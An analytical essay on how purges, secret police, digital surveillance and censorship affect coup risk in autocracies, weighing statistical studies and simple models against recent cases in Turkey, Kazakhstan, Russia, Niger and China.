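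Purges can therefore raise the risk of a coup even if rulers carry them out when that risk is low. Suppose that the yearly risk is 2 percent when elites are disorganised and 8 percent when they are organised, and that a purge adds 3 percentage points. If rulers purge only when elites are disorganised, the risk in years with a purge is 5 percent. If elites are organised in half of the remaining years, the average risk in those years is also 5 percent. Comparing the two groups of years would suggest that purges make no difference, although each purge raises the risk from 2 to 5 percent. If frightened rulers instead purged when elites were organised, the same comparison would exaggerate how much purges raise the risk.

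Surveillance could make this problem worse for researchers. A ruler who can see when his generals are divided will time his purges better, so they will look safer than purges would be for a ruler who had to guess.

In data on 16 dictatorships from 1922 to 2020, imprisonment was the most common way to purge elites, according to *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at a Glance. Execution may provoke other members of the regime, while an exiled or demoted rival can still plot revenge. A ruler with good digital surveillance may not need to imprison a dismissed general, because the ruler can keep watching him.

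Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that purging senior officers can also deter unrest among people outside the elite, because it shows that the regime can identify and remove powerful people it distrusts. Other insiders might conclude from a purge that plotting is hopeless, or that loyalty no longer protects them.

Purges are hard to measure. Baturo and Olar point out that scholars often lump them together with reshuffles, and that it is not always clear whether a new post is a reward or a punishment. For example, a minister who becomes an ambassador may have lost the ruler's trust or been rewarded with an easier job.

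Bove and Rivera also study elected legislatures, which are an alternative to both spying and purging. They estimate that an autocracy without an elected legislature faces nearly seven times the coup risk of an autocracy with one. They argue that a legislature lets insiders bargain over policy and lets the ruler see who is dissatisfied. The figure is probably too high, because coups often close legislatures. When Bove and Rivera measure the legislature a year earlier, the estimate falls by more than half, though it remains significant. This is still stronger evidence than they have for purges, and it suggests that a ruler can learn something about insiders by giving them a place to complain.

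### Soviet and Western patrons

Some rulers got their protection against coups from a foreign patron. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey 2020) studies autocracies that had a great power as a patron between 1946 and 2010. Those with Soviet support were less likely to collapse, but support from the United States, France or Britain made no such difference. Casey argues that this is because the Soviet Union imposed effective measures against coups on its clients, while Western patrons gave their clients no such help and left them open to military overthrow.

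His finding supports the idea that outsiders can transfer control over insiders from one regime to another. It doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because Soviet support also included arms, money and, in much of Eastern Europe, troops who might have put down a coup themselves. The main outcome he measures is also regime collapse rather than coups.

Casey's evidence overlaps with Choulis's. The secret police on Choulis's list include those of East Germany, Poland, Bulgaria, Mongolia, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, which were all Soviet clients at some point. Choulis shows that communist regimes were not significantly more likely than other autocracies to have a secret police, but his models of coup attempts don't adjust for Soviet support. Some of the effect he attributes to secret police may therefore come from other forms of Soviet support, or some of the effect Casey attributes to Soviet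 support may come from secret police. The two studies should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

If Soviet measures worked because they changed how the regime controlled its officers, a government that only imports surveillance equipment today may gain little protection. Companies that sell cameras and interception equipment do not usually reorganise the buyer's army or change its chain of command. A patron that also trains the operators and keeps access to the system could give the ruler an independent check on his own security chief. But the patron would also know which generals were discontented, and could use that knowledge if it wanted to replace the ruler.

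### From informers to software

Secret police and digital surveillance are most alike in their basic task, which is to look for signs of a conspiracy before anyone acts. Both also make officers afraid to confide in each other. Secret police already tapped telephones, so reading an officer's messages extends an old method. If Choulis's estimate reflects a real effect, organised monitoring can prevent coups as well as protests, and digital monitoring could plausibly do the same.

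But secret police combined surveillance with punishment, and Choulis's definition requires both, so his estimate cannot separate the effect of knowing about plots from the effect of fearing torture. Spyware gives a ruler better information, but he still needs people who will arrest a general on his orders.

Informers and software also collect different information. An informer in a regiment can report a conversation in the mess and notice who has stopped speaking to whom, while spyware is useless against officers who leave their phones at home. But an informer knows only his own circle, and software can search everyone's contacts for unusual patterns. Digital tools would probably improve on the old methods most where a regime uses both together.

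Digital surveillance needs far fewer people than a traditional secret police force. According to Greitens's figures, East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 inhabitants, or one for every 67 if informants are counted. The Soviet Union had one for every 5,830, and Chad in the 1980s had one for every 10,000. Few states could afford a Stasi, so software that does some of its work could make it much easier to watch whole populations. It should help less with watching elites, because there are so few of them. Even if each agent could follow only ten people, a ruler would need just 500 agents to watch 5,000 senior officers and officials, though rulers have always had more trouble trusting such agents than recruiting enough of them.

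The record of older secret police may be a poor guide to the loyalty of people who run digital surveillance. Choulis argues that secret police were loyal because rulers recruited people with little education and few other prospects, whose violence then made them fear what would happen if the regime fell. The engineers who run a surveillance system can find work elsewhere and may never have hurt anyone directly. A ruler would need fewer engineers than secret police but would have less hold over each one. Even secret police who feared the regime's collapse may have been willing to replace its leader.

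Records could help a ruler control these people. After communism fell in Eastern Europe, the files of the secret police became public and new governments barred former agents from their security services. Paper files mostly exposed agents after the regime had gone. A digital system can log every search as it happens, so a ruler could see that his security chief had looked up the commander of the presidential guard, or had stopped looking into a friend. This works only if the chief can't edit the log. A digital archive is also easier to steal than paper files, and one disloyal technician could copy material on the entire elite.

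Rulers have long spied on their own security agencies, and digital tools make this easier. The KGB placed agents inside Soviet military intelligence, and a ruler today could have a small team monitor the phones of an entire agency. But a security agency can use the same tools against the ruler. The KGB spied even on Mikhail Gorbachev, and its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, was one of the plotters in the August 1991 coup attempt against him.

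## Does suppressing protest and information also change the risk of a coup?

Digital repression could change the risk of a coup even if nobody read officers' messages. Plotters watch the public to judge how weak the ruler is, and they worry about what crowds will do if they remove him. Digital repression seems to reduce protest, so if protest leads to coups, censoring and monitoring ordinary citizens should make coups rarer too. But there is also evidence that rulers are safer from their own colleagues when the public is able to revolt. If so, silencing the public removes a deterrent to coups.

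### Protest as a signal to plotters

Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, give several reasons why protest should encourage coups. Protest shows that the public considers the regime illegitimate and creates a favourable climate for reforms after a coup. It also helps plotters coordinate and makes foreign governments less likely to punish them. They expected protests to matter most when they were peaceful or close to the capital, and tested these ideas on a worldwide sample of coup attempts from 1951 to 2005, using a database of individual protest events.

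The results support them. The study covers 403 coup attempts in 150 countries, according to Peace Science Digest's summary, *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*. Protest near the capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250 percent, while protest elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protest raised it by nearly 75 percent and violent protest by 13 percent. The digest concludes that nonviolence is almost six times as effective, but this is the ratio of the two increases. The likelihood of a coup is only about 55 percent higher with nonviolent than with violent protest (1.75 divided by 1.13).

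The effect of digital repression on the risk of a coup therefore depends heavily on which protests it prevents. Frantz and colleagues count protests in the provinces as well as in the capital, so censorship that mostly prevents small provincial gatherings could reduce their count considerably and leave the risk of a coup almost unchanged. The effect on coups could be large if censorship mostly prevents large peaceful marches in the capital, which probably depend more on open organisation than riots do.

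Protests and coups may also have a common cause. A recession or a disputed election can both prompt protests and turn officers against the ruler, and plotters sometimes encourage demonstrations as a pretext for a coup. In those cases, preventing the protests might not prevent the coup.

Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, explain how a crowd could help plotters. Each citizen has some idea of how strong the leadership is, and the size of a protest reflects these ideas together, where every member of the elite can see it. An insider who sees a large crowd learns that the ruler may be weak. He also knows that every other insider has seen the same crowd, which gives him more reason to expect them to act. Casper and Tyson show that elites therefore "overreact" to protest, giving it more weight than its information about the ruler justifies.

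The coordination model used earlier shows how strong this effect can be. In the example with imprecise information, only regimes with a strength below about 0.20 fell when insiders initially believed that the regime's average strength was 2. If a protest lowers this shared belief to 1, the threshold rises to about 0.76. If only one insider had learned the same thing privately, he might have become willing to join, but the threshold would not have changed because everyone else's expectations would have stayed the same.

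Tyson and Smith (2016) argue more generally that one group's success in coordinating affects another's. They suggest that during the Arab Spring the organisation of religious opposition groups helped secular groups, and arguably members of the regimes, to coordinate.

Casper and Tyson also find that protest has a stronger effect on coups where the media are free. Better-informed citizens are more likely to turn out when the leadership is weak, so elites can learn more from the size of the crowd. The Journalist's Resource quotes their estimate that the change in the effect is "almost four times bigger" when a country moves from a partly free to a fully free press, presumably compared with a move from an unfree to a partly free one. They give Libya in 2011 as an example. It had no independent press and almost no social media, so the protests did not help ambitious elites to coordinate, and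 Muammar Gaddafi fell to NATO-backed rebels rather than a coup.

On this account, censorship protects a ruler from coups in two ways, by reducing protest and by making any remaining protest less informative. The second benefit may be small for most autocrats, because few autocracies have a fully free press to suppress. If moving from an unfree to a partly free press strengthens the link between protest and coups by one unit, and moving from a partly free to a free press strengthens it by almost four more, then an autocrat who makes a partly free press unfree weakens the link by only about a fifth of the total difference.

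### How fear of an uprising restrains insiders

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) argue in *Why do Autocrats Disclose* that a coup is dangerous for the insiders who attempt it, because it may show the public that the regime is weak and prompt a revolt that removes them along with the leader. The danger is greater when citizens can mobilise easily, so a ruler can deter rivals from attempting a coup by leaving the public able to revolt. One way to do this is to publish credible economic data. Citizens who read that living standards have fallen know that others have read it too, which makes it safer to protest.

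In their model, the ruler takes a share λ (lambda) of the regime's income and the rest of the elite gets 1 − λ. If they stay together, a factor r increases the value of what both receive. An uprising brings everyone down with probability p, but if the elite removes the ruler first, that probability rises to ωp, where ω (omega) is greater than 1. The elite keeps the ruler if:

(1 − p)(1 − λ)r ≥ (1 − ωp)λ

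Let λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 and ω = 2. If the chance of an uprising is 20 percent, loyalty is worth 0.384 to the elite and a coup is worth 0.36, so the ruler stays. If he then censors the public and the chance falls to 5 percent, loyalty is worth 0.456 and a coup 0.54, so the elite removes him. With these values, he stays in power only if the chance of an uprising is at least one in six. If a coup would triple the danger instead of doubling it, one in eleven is enough. A ruler can therefore censor more without provoking a coup if his removal would be very likely to bring down the whole regime.

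Hollyer and his co-authors measure transparency by whether governments reported 240 economic series to the World Bank between 1980 and 2010. They then estimate the risk that a sitting ruler is removed by a coup in a given year. Their main sample has 89 leaders, 36 of whom fell to a coup. An increase of one standard deviation in transparency is associated with a 35 to 40 percent lower risk. For a new ruler, the first-year risk is about 3.25 percent in a country at the 10th percentile of transparency and 1.75 percent in one at the 90th.

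These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval runs from a 3 to a 58 percent reduction, and with a different classification of regimes its lower end is about zero. When the model allows the effect of transparency to vary with economic growth, the estimate hardly changes, but most of the intervals include zero. The data also leave out failed coups, so a lower hazard could mean that plotters tried less often or that they failed more often. Only fewer attempts would fit the idea that fear of an uprising deters plotters.

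Hollyer and his co-authors do not claim to have proved causation. They acknowledge that more competent autocrats may be better at both publishing statistics and managing rivals, and they adjust for national income as a rough measure of state capacity. Another kind of selection works in the opposite direction. They find that rulers disclose more in their first five years and less in personalist regimes, as expected if rulers disclose when they have most to fear from insiders. If their coup models do not fully account for this difference in danger, the omission would hide a protective effect of disclosure rather than create a false one.

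Their earlier work found that more transparent autocracies had more frequent protests and strikes. A one-standard-deviation increase in transparency raised the hazard of democratisation by 38 to 61 percent. A ruler who opens up therefore lowers the risk from his colleagues but raises the risk from the public.

Transparent autocracies have fewer coups, which seems to contradict Johnson and Thyne. If transparency leads to protest and protest leads to coups, they should have more. The most likely explanation is that a possible protest and an actual protest affect insiders differently. Before protests begin, insiders hold back because a coup might start an uprising. Once crowds have gathered, that danger is already present, and removing the ruler may be the elite's best chance of getting people to go home. Hollyer and his co-authors note that the elite's reasoning may change when protests have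 begun. Digital repression reduces protest, which removes an occasion for a coup, but it also reduces the public's ability to mobilize, which removes a reason for insiders not to attempt one.

It is less clear whether their result applies to digital repression. A government can publish its inflation rate and still block Facebook, or withhold economic data and leave Facebook open. The measure is also a poor guide to what insiders know. In a model by Boix and Svolik, which Hollyer and his co-authors discuss, transparency reduces coups because members of the regime can see whether the leader is amassing power at their expense. They might still be able to see this when the government censors what the public sees, since insiders have their own sources.

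The public may also help a ruler directly. In Venezuela in 2002 and Turkey in 2016, mass protests helped the president regain control after soldiers had moved against him. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (2021) models a ruler who wants citizens to protest only if his colleagues overthrow him. When citizens have good reason to protest against the ruler, or to defend him after a coup, a freer press makes them more likely to do so, so he has to weigh the risk of protest against the risk of a coup. In the model, rulers tolerate more media freedom when citizens think badly of them, presumably because such citizens will not rescue a ruler unless they learn something in his favour.

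Digital control could help protect a ruler from both protests and coups, if he can block calls to protest on ordinary days and broadcast his own call for help during a coup. But if the plotters control the network during the coup, they can use the ruler's own system to keep his supporters at home.

### When rulers use too little force, or too much

Research on conventional repression gives rulers contradictory advice about protests that have already started. Tanneberg (2020), in *The Politics of Repression Under Authoritarian Rule*, studies 253 coup attempts in 198 authoritarian regimes between 1949 and 2007. He expects violence against an organised opposition campaign to provoke coups because it exposes a weak leadership. He also expects this effect to be smaller where the regime routinely restricts political activity. In simplified form, his model is:

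log odds of a coup attempt = α + β₁c + β₂v + β₃cv + β₄r + β₅cvr

The variable c is 1 during a campaign and 0 otherwise, v is violence compared with the regime's own average, and r is how restrictive the regime is compared with other regimes. The starting level α differs by regime. The effect of more violence is β₂ without a campaign and β₂ + β₃ + β₅r during one, so restrictions reduce the harm from violence during a campaign if β₅ is negative. Tanneberg estimates the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions and are useful for events as rare as coups. He concludes that once citizens have formed a campaign, repression can only make things worse for the ruler, because it creates conflict inside the regime.

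Digital repression is closer to the study's measure of restrictions than to its measure of violence. The study compares levels of violence within a regime, but it compares levels of restriction between regimes. Its estimate for restrictions could therefore reflect other differences between those regimes, a common problem with pooled estimates. This limits what the study can show about digital repression.

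*Tenure through Tyranny* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood, 2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that coups can follow weak repression because soldiers value order and remove a leader who seems unwilling to defend it. In 1999, for example, commanders of Iran's Revolutionary Guard wrote to President Mohammad Khatami to criticise his security forces' reluctance to suppress student protests, and threatened to take control themselves. The paper attributes revolutions to citizens' outrage at excessive force.

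To test this, Davenport and colleagues predict how many acts of repression a government would normally carry out in a month, given recent protest and violence, elections, population, income and other conditions. They subtract the prediction from the actual number and relate the difference to how leaders lost power in the following month. Their data cover 69 African and Latin American states from 1990 to 2006, or about 10,900 months of leaders' time in office.

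A leader's risk of having lost power to a coup by his 40th month is nearly 4 percent when repression is two standard deviations below the predicted level, and close to zero when it is two standard deviations above. Over the same range, the risk of losing power to a revolution rises from almost zero to about 1.5 percent.

Disloyalty in the army could also explain the coup result, because soldiers carry out some of the repression and those planning a coup may refuse to do so. Davenport and colleagues describe how security forces in Burma in 1988 allowed daily protests and sympathised with the protesters, some joining them, before General Saw Maung seized power that September. The weak response may have angered the generals, but it may also have been a sign that the ruler had already lost control of his forces. Measuring repression one month earlier does little to rule this out, because disloyalty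 can begin long before that. The number of coups also seems to be small. The estimate for one control variable, involvement in an international conflict, is −15.9, the kind of extreme value that appears when an outcome never occurs in one group.

The two studies could both be right because they measure different things. Tanneberg compares a regime's violence with its usual level, while Davenport and colleagues compare it with the level the challenge would normally provoke. Suppose a government that usually carries out one act of repression a month responds to a huge campaign with five, when such a campaign would normally bring eight. Its violence has risen sharply by Tanneberg's kind of comparison, but by the other it is three acts below the expected level. If a coup followed, the first study would treat it as evidence that repression raises the risk of a coup, and the second as evidence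 that restraint does. Tanneberg also studies coup attempts, while Davenport and colleagues count only coups that removed the leader.

The theory in *Tenure through Tyranny* shows one way that censorship could lower the risk of a coup. It makes the total danger to a leader depend on the level of repression R:

total hazard = h₀(α/R + βR²)

The first term is the risk of a coup, which falls as repression (R) rises, and the second is the risk of revolution. Here h₀ is the leader's baseline risk, α is how strongly the military wants repression, and β is how strongly citizens react against it. The total risk is smallest when R is the cube root of α/(2β).

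With α = 0.25 and β = 1, the best level of repression is 0.5 and the coup term is 0.5. If censorship hides killings from the public so well that β falls to 0.5, the best level rises to about 0.63 and the coup term falls to about 0.40, because the ruler can use more of the force his officers want without provoking a revolution. Davenport and colleagues point out that social media can work against him by spreading pictures of police violence faster, but that state-backed accounts can also spread his version of events. Their data end too early to show which effect is larger.

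They also review two earlier studies that separate physical violence from restrictions on the freedoms people need to organise, such as speech and assembly. Both found that these restrictions made leaders less likely to lose office, and Abel Escribà-Folch's study found this for different types of removal. The restrictions are the closest older equivalent to online censorship, so the finding is a reason to doubt that secrecy endangers rulers as much as Hollyer and his co-authors imply. The two studies disagree about the effect of physical violence.

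### Adding the effects together

If digital repression affects coups both through protest and directly, its total effect on the yearly risk is approximately:

(change in the chance of protest) × (extra coup risk in a year with protest) + direct effect

The inputs below are illustrative, though the studies suggest their rough size. Frantz and colleagues' estimates of how much digital repression lowers the chance of a protest range from about 5 percentage points to more than 30. Johnson and Thyne estimate that nonviolent protest raises the risk of a coup by 75 percent and that protest near the capital raises it by 250 percent. If the risk is 2 percent in a year without protest, those increases add 1.5 and 5 percentage points. The example also assumes a direct effect, in which silencing the public makes insiders less afraid of an uprising and so adds either 0.2 or 0.5 points to the risk.

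| Fall in the chance of protest (points) | Extra coup risk in a protest year (points) | Effect through protest | Direct effect of secrecy | Total change in coup risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.075 | +0.2 | +0.125 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −0.45 | +0.2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |

The first two rows differ only in how much protest falls, yet the sign changes between them. Both values for that fall are within the range of published estimates. The sign changes again between the last two rows because of the direct effect, which nobody has measured for digital repression.

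Filling that gap with the estimate from *Why do Autocrats Disclose* would count some of the effect twice, because the estimate covers everything that goes with transparency, including any coups that result from the additional protests. If protest does cause coups, transparency must restrain insiders by more than the estimate suggests, since the overall risk of a coup is still lower.

The multiplication also requires strong assumptions. Protest must cause the extra coup risk in protest years, rather than a recession, for example, causing both the protest and the risk. The protests that digital repression prevents must also raise coup risk as much as the average protest in Johnson and Thyne's data, which include democracies and end in 2005, before most of the tools existed. Even if these assumptions hold, the formula leaves out any change in how much the elite learns from a given protest.

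Evidence that digital repression reduces protest is a reason to expect fewer coups like Burma's in 1988, when a mass movement gave officers their opportunity. We can infer much less from it about coups by insiders, such as a defence minister, who don't need protests to seize power. Digital repression may even make them more willing to attempt a coup if they no longer expect protests afterwards.

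## What do recent coups, mutinies and purges show about surveillance of insiders?

Individual cases can sometimes show what a ruler knew on the day his officers moved against him, which statistics on secret police and protest cannot. Comparing cases is most informative when they differ in how well the state could monitor its own officials and in whether the challenger controlled a security service. Turkey in 2016, Russia in 2023 and China since 2023 all had powerful intelligence services, which the challengers or suspects did not run. Kazakhstan in 2022 also had a powerful service, but prosecutors accused its chief. Niger had far less capacity to monitor anyone. The commander of its presidential guard seized power in July 2023, and soldiers from outside the guard tried to do so in August 2026. Benin had a similar attempt in December 2025, but Niger allows a closer comparison because its guard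 was on opposite sides in 2023 and 2026.

Known cases can show how surveillance fails, but not how often, because they overrepresent plots that surfaced. Suppose that officers begin 100 conspiracies and surveillance quietly stops 80 of them. Outsiders learn only of the other 20, and anyone who studied those would wrongly conclude that surveillance always fails.

Including foiled plots is of limited help, because governments choose which ones to announce. In late September 2025, Nigeria's military arrested a group of serving and retired officers and called this a routine internal process. It later acknowledged investigating a plot against President Bola Tinubu. The fullest public account, Premium Times' *Nigeria* (2026), draws on about 7,400 pages of investigation records. Investigators considered the main organiser to be Colonel Mohammed Ma'aji, who had twice failed to win promotion. One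 participant had come to regard him as a "joker" who couldn't deliver the logistics, so the plot might have collapsed without any arrests.

The defence minister insists that the plot was genuine (Premium Times, September 2026). But some of the accused told a court martial that military intelligence had forced them to copy or sign statements officials had already written (Omonobi, 2026, *Military postpones ruling in alleged coup plot trial against Tinubu*). The prosecution says the statements were voluntary. By the end of September, the court had postponed its ruling on this evidence four times.

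Some reported plots are supported by even less evidence. News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026) describes a conspiracy that the security forces supposedly stopped on 3 January thanks to timely intelligence. Two days later, the government had not issued a formal statement about it. Fabricated stories about coups in the country had also circulated throughout 2025.

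### Turkey: a warning on the afternoon of the coup

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces blocked bridges in Istanbul, bombed parliament and took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, hostage. The attempt collapsed by the next morning, after some 250 people had died, not counting the plotters. The government blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher in the United States once allied with President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party. Gülen, who died in 2024, denied ordering the coup, and how far his movement directed the soldiers remains disputed.

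That afternoon, an army pilot came to the headquarters of the National Intelligence Organisation (MIT) and reported that he had orders to help seize its director, Hakan Fidan. Fidan alerted the general staff, and in the early evening Akar grounded military aircraft and banned troop movements. The plotters had meant to start at three in the morning but began about five hours early, when the streets were still full of people who could resist them.

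The warning therefore disrupted the coup but did not prevent it. It also came from a person who changed sides, not from an intercepted message. Erdoğan said he heard of the coup from his brother-in-law and acknowledged intelligence failings, but kept Fidan in his post. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, then leader of the opposition, called the events a "controlled coup", meaning the government knew in advance and let the plotters act. No public evidence has established this.

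The warning may have come late partly because MIT had little authority to spy on the armed forces. A decree of August 2017 placed the agency under the president and empowered it to gather intelligence on military personnel. But Turkish officials said soon after the coup that MIT had been working since 2015 on data from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app used by the network that the government blames. If so, the agency had identified many suspected members of the network without discovering what some of them were planning.

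The data may even have influenced the timing. The military council that decides promotions and dismissals was due to meet in early August, and officers suspected of links to Gülen had reason to expect it to remove them. Many analysts think this prompted the plotters to act when they did.

After the coup, ByLock became a basis for mass prosecutions. Turkish courts held that the application was for the exclusive use of Gülen's organisation and treated its use as proof of membership in a terrorist group. The authorities identified around 100,000 users. The general staff counted 8,651 soldiers, including conscripts and cadets, as participants in the coup. Even if all of them had used ByLock, fewer than 9% of users would have taken part. Using the application might have been a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but it was weak evidence that a particular person had joined the coup.

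In *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the conviction of one such user. The offence requires specific intent, but the Turkish courts had not established his individual intent and had in effect made using ByLock a crime in itself. The court found violations of the right to a fair trial, the freedom of association and the rule against punishment without law, as the civil liberties group Statewatch explains in its analysis. The court had about 8,500 similar applications pending and called the problem systemic.

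Turkey's justice minister called the judgment unacceptable because Turkish courts at every level had found the evidence sufficient, Euronews (2023) reported. A Turkish court then reaffirmed Yalçınkaya's conviction, according to the Arrested Lawyers Initiative, an advocacy group. The Strasbourg court later found that Turkey had also denied 239 other people a fair trial, Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports. These rulings make the number of convictions a poor measure of how many plotters surveillance identified. They do not show that the data were useless to an intelligence service, because they concern criminal guilt.

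### Kazakhstan: the case against the intelligence chief

In early January 2022, protests over the price of liquefied gas, a common car fuel, began in western Kazakhstan and spread across the country. On 5 January, crowds in Almaty stormed the city hall and the airport. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's government shut down the internet. Tokayev took over the Security Council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and asked a Russian-led alliance to send troops. The official death toll was 238.

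Tokayev also dismissed Karim Massimov, the head of the National Security Committee (KNB), and the KNB detained him on suspicion of treason the next day. The KNB is the main domestic intelligence agency and can intercept telephone and internet traffic, so it was best placed to warn the president. Tokayev told parliament that the agency had been unable, or unwilling, to recognise the threat. He said some of its local chiefs had abandoned their buildings and left weapons and secret documents behind.

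In April 2023, a court sentenced Massimov to 18 years in prison for treason, attempting to seize power by force, and abuse of office. The trial was secret, so outsiders can't examine the evidence for a plot. The government has also never substantiated Tokayev's claim that 20,000 "terrorists", some of them from abroad, attacked Almaty.

The failure to warn could have at least three explanations. Massimov may have known that violence was coming and kept quiet, as prosecutors allege. The KNB may have misjudged a protest over fuel prices that escalated within three days. Or Tokayev may have blamed Massimov, a former prime minister close to Nazarbayev, in order to break his predecessor's hold on the security services. More than one of these could be true. The KNB's internal reports from before 5 January would help distinguish between these explanations by showing what its leaders knew and whether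 they passed it on.

Kazakhstan also shows that a ruler may know little about who is watching him. In 2021, journalists found Tokayev's number on a leaked list of phone numbers that they linked to clients of the Pegasus spyware. The list does not prove that anyone accessed his phone, and the journalists did not establish who had selected his number.

### Russia: a mutiny that others saw coming

Yevgeny Prigozhin ran Wagner, a state-funded private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine. On 24 June 2023, his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. He called off the advance that evening, about 200 kilometres from the capital, after Belarus's president brokered a deal. President Vladimir Putin called the revolt treason. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leadership, not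 the government. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, that aim would make it a mutiny rather than a coup attempt.

Wagner had tanks and thousands of experienced soldiers but did not control any of the state's intelligence services. The Federal Security Service (FSB) has direct access to Russian telephone and internet traffic, but it hardly needed surveillance to learn that Prigozhin was discontented, because he had been insulting the defence minister in public for months. On 10 June, the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Signing would have ended Prigozhin's control of his force, and he refused.

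Unnamed United States officials told American newspapers that they had detected preparations for Prigozhin's rebellion by the middle of June. Viktor Zolotov, who commands Russia's National Guard, said afterwards that leaks from Prigozhin's camp had indicated a rebellion between 22 and 25 June. Press reports, also based on unnamed officials, claim that Russia's security services alerted Putin two or three days in advance. The Kremlin has not confirmed this, and Zolotov had reason to make his own service look well informed.

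Whatever Putin knew, the state did not arrest Prigozhin or block the road to Rostov. Putin may have thought Prigozhin was bluffing, or been reluctant to attack a force that had just captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut for him. Subordinates may also have waited for instructions that did not come. Intercepting more calls would not have solved any of these problems.

It is also unclear whether any serving generals were involved. American officials said that General Sergei Surovikin, who had once commanded the invasion of Ukraine, knew of the plan. He lost his post that August, but the authorities never announced charges against him. The FSB opened a criminal case against Prigozhin and dropped it within days. He died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny, and the Kremlin denied any part in it.

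### Niger: the guard on both sides

General Abdourahamane Tiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica's commentary *Mali* (2026). In March 2021, the guard repelled an attack on the palace two days before Mohamed Bazoum took office as president. On 26 July 2023, it detained Bazoum. The next day, the army command announced that it supported the takeover to avoid bloodshed between different forces, and Tiani became head of state.

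Bazoum's government could legally intercept phone calls under a 2020 law, but its technical means were modest. It is not clear whether anybody warned him. People close to him told journalists he had been planning to replace Tiani, which suggests he had some doubts about the general or at least wanted his own man in the post. Tiani justified the coup by citing worsening security and bad governance, but he also had a personal reason to act if he knew he was about to lose his command.

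Better interception would have helped Bazoum only if people outside the guard had run it and he had other troops to protect him while he dismissed Tiani. The guard controlled access to the president, so it could detain him without persuading the rest of the army. The other commanders then had to choose between accepting his detention and fighting in the capital while the guard held him.

Three years later, Tiani needed the guard to save him. On the night of 28 to 29 August 2026, soldiers seized part of Air Base 101 at Niamey's airport and attacked the presidential palace. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites diplomatic and security sources who told AFP that the guard drove the soldiers back from the palace and retook the base with Russian help. Russia's Africa Corps has an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in Niger. *Inside the 24-hour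 mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (ABC News, 2026) cites analysts who say the mutineers held out at the base for hours until the Russ

personnel intervened on the ground and from the air.

The mutineers were mostly young soldiers who had been fighting jihadist groups. Their grievances were known. Attacks on the army had become frequent, and the guard received the best equipment and the safest postings. The mutiny was also the third outbreak of violence at the airport that year. No published account mentions a warning about the specific plan. A second commentary, allAfrica's *Niger* (2026), reports that official sources placed the mutineers in a security and intelligence battalion at the base. If this is right, they may have been closer to military intelligence than ordinary infantry, but nothing suggests they controlled the monitoring of other officers.

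Niger's government disputes that the mutiny was a coup attempt. Xinhua's *Mutiny attempt in Niger's capital brought under control* (2026) quotes its first statement, which said soldiers had breached discipline and tried to detain their comrades. The government later called it a "spontaneous outburst". Yvan Guichaoua, a researcher at the Bonn International Centre for Conflict Studies, argues in RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) that an attack on the palace, national television and the airport follows the classic pattern of a coup. He also notes that official media blame French destabilisation, which is hard to reconcile with a spontaneous outburst. An officer claimed on state television that people abroad had made calls to influence events, but the authorities have not published evidence of these calls.

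If the violence really was spontaneous, there was little planning for surveillance to detect. If several units coordinated it, as Guichaoua believes, the intelligence services either missed the preparations or did not stop them.

The two Nigerien cases fit the statistical finding that rival forces make coups less likely to succeed once they begin, if those forces stay loyal. But the cases also differ in other ways. The roughly 1,500 French soldiers stationed in Niger in 2023 did not intervene, whereas the Russians did in 2026. The 2026 mutineers were also younger and less senior than Tiani had been. Guichaoua writes that it was unclear throughout the day whether the Republican Guard, a separate force, would stay loyal, and that there were rumours that army units might change sides. Many people were waiting to see who would win, much like the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana.

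### China: purges without a known plot

Unlike in the other cases, there is no public evidence of an attempted coup in China. The case is still informative because the country's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed an unusually large number of senior officers while overseeing one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems.

In July 2023, Xi replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. He dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu, that October, and the Communist Party expelled Li for bribery in 2024. The party expelled nine more senior officers in October 2025, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint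 staff. Of the seven men named to the commission in 2022, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the head of its anti-corruption body, had not been removed or put under investigation.

The dismissals and investigations are well established, but the reasons for them are not. The authorities cite corruption and breaches of discipline. The army's newspaper also accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of undermining the system that gives Xi the final say over the military, which suggests a political offence. Rumours of a coup plot circulated online without proof. Corruption is so common in the Chinese military that investigators could find evidence against many officers, so even a genuine case does not explain why Xi acted against one general and not another.

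China's armed forces have political commissars, party committees and investigators to watch officers. The nine officers expelled in 2025 included at least one of the people in charge of this work, Miao Hua, who had headed the department responsible for political loyalty and senior appointments. Either Miao had misled Xi about the officers he recommended, or Xi no longer trusted a loyal subordinate. Both would be a problem for a ruler who relies on that department to decide whom to trust.

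The purges could mean that monitoring works and lets Xi remove disloyal generals before they can conspire. They could equally mean that monitoring failed for years, since Xi had promoted many of these men himself. Or they could result from accusations that rival factions brought to him. All three would produce the same public record of dismissals with no coup attempt.
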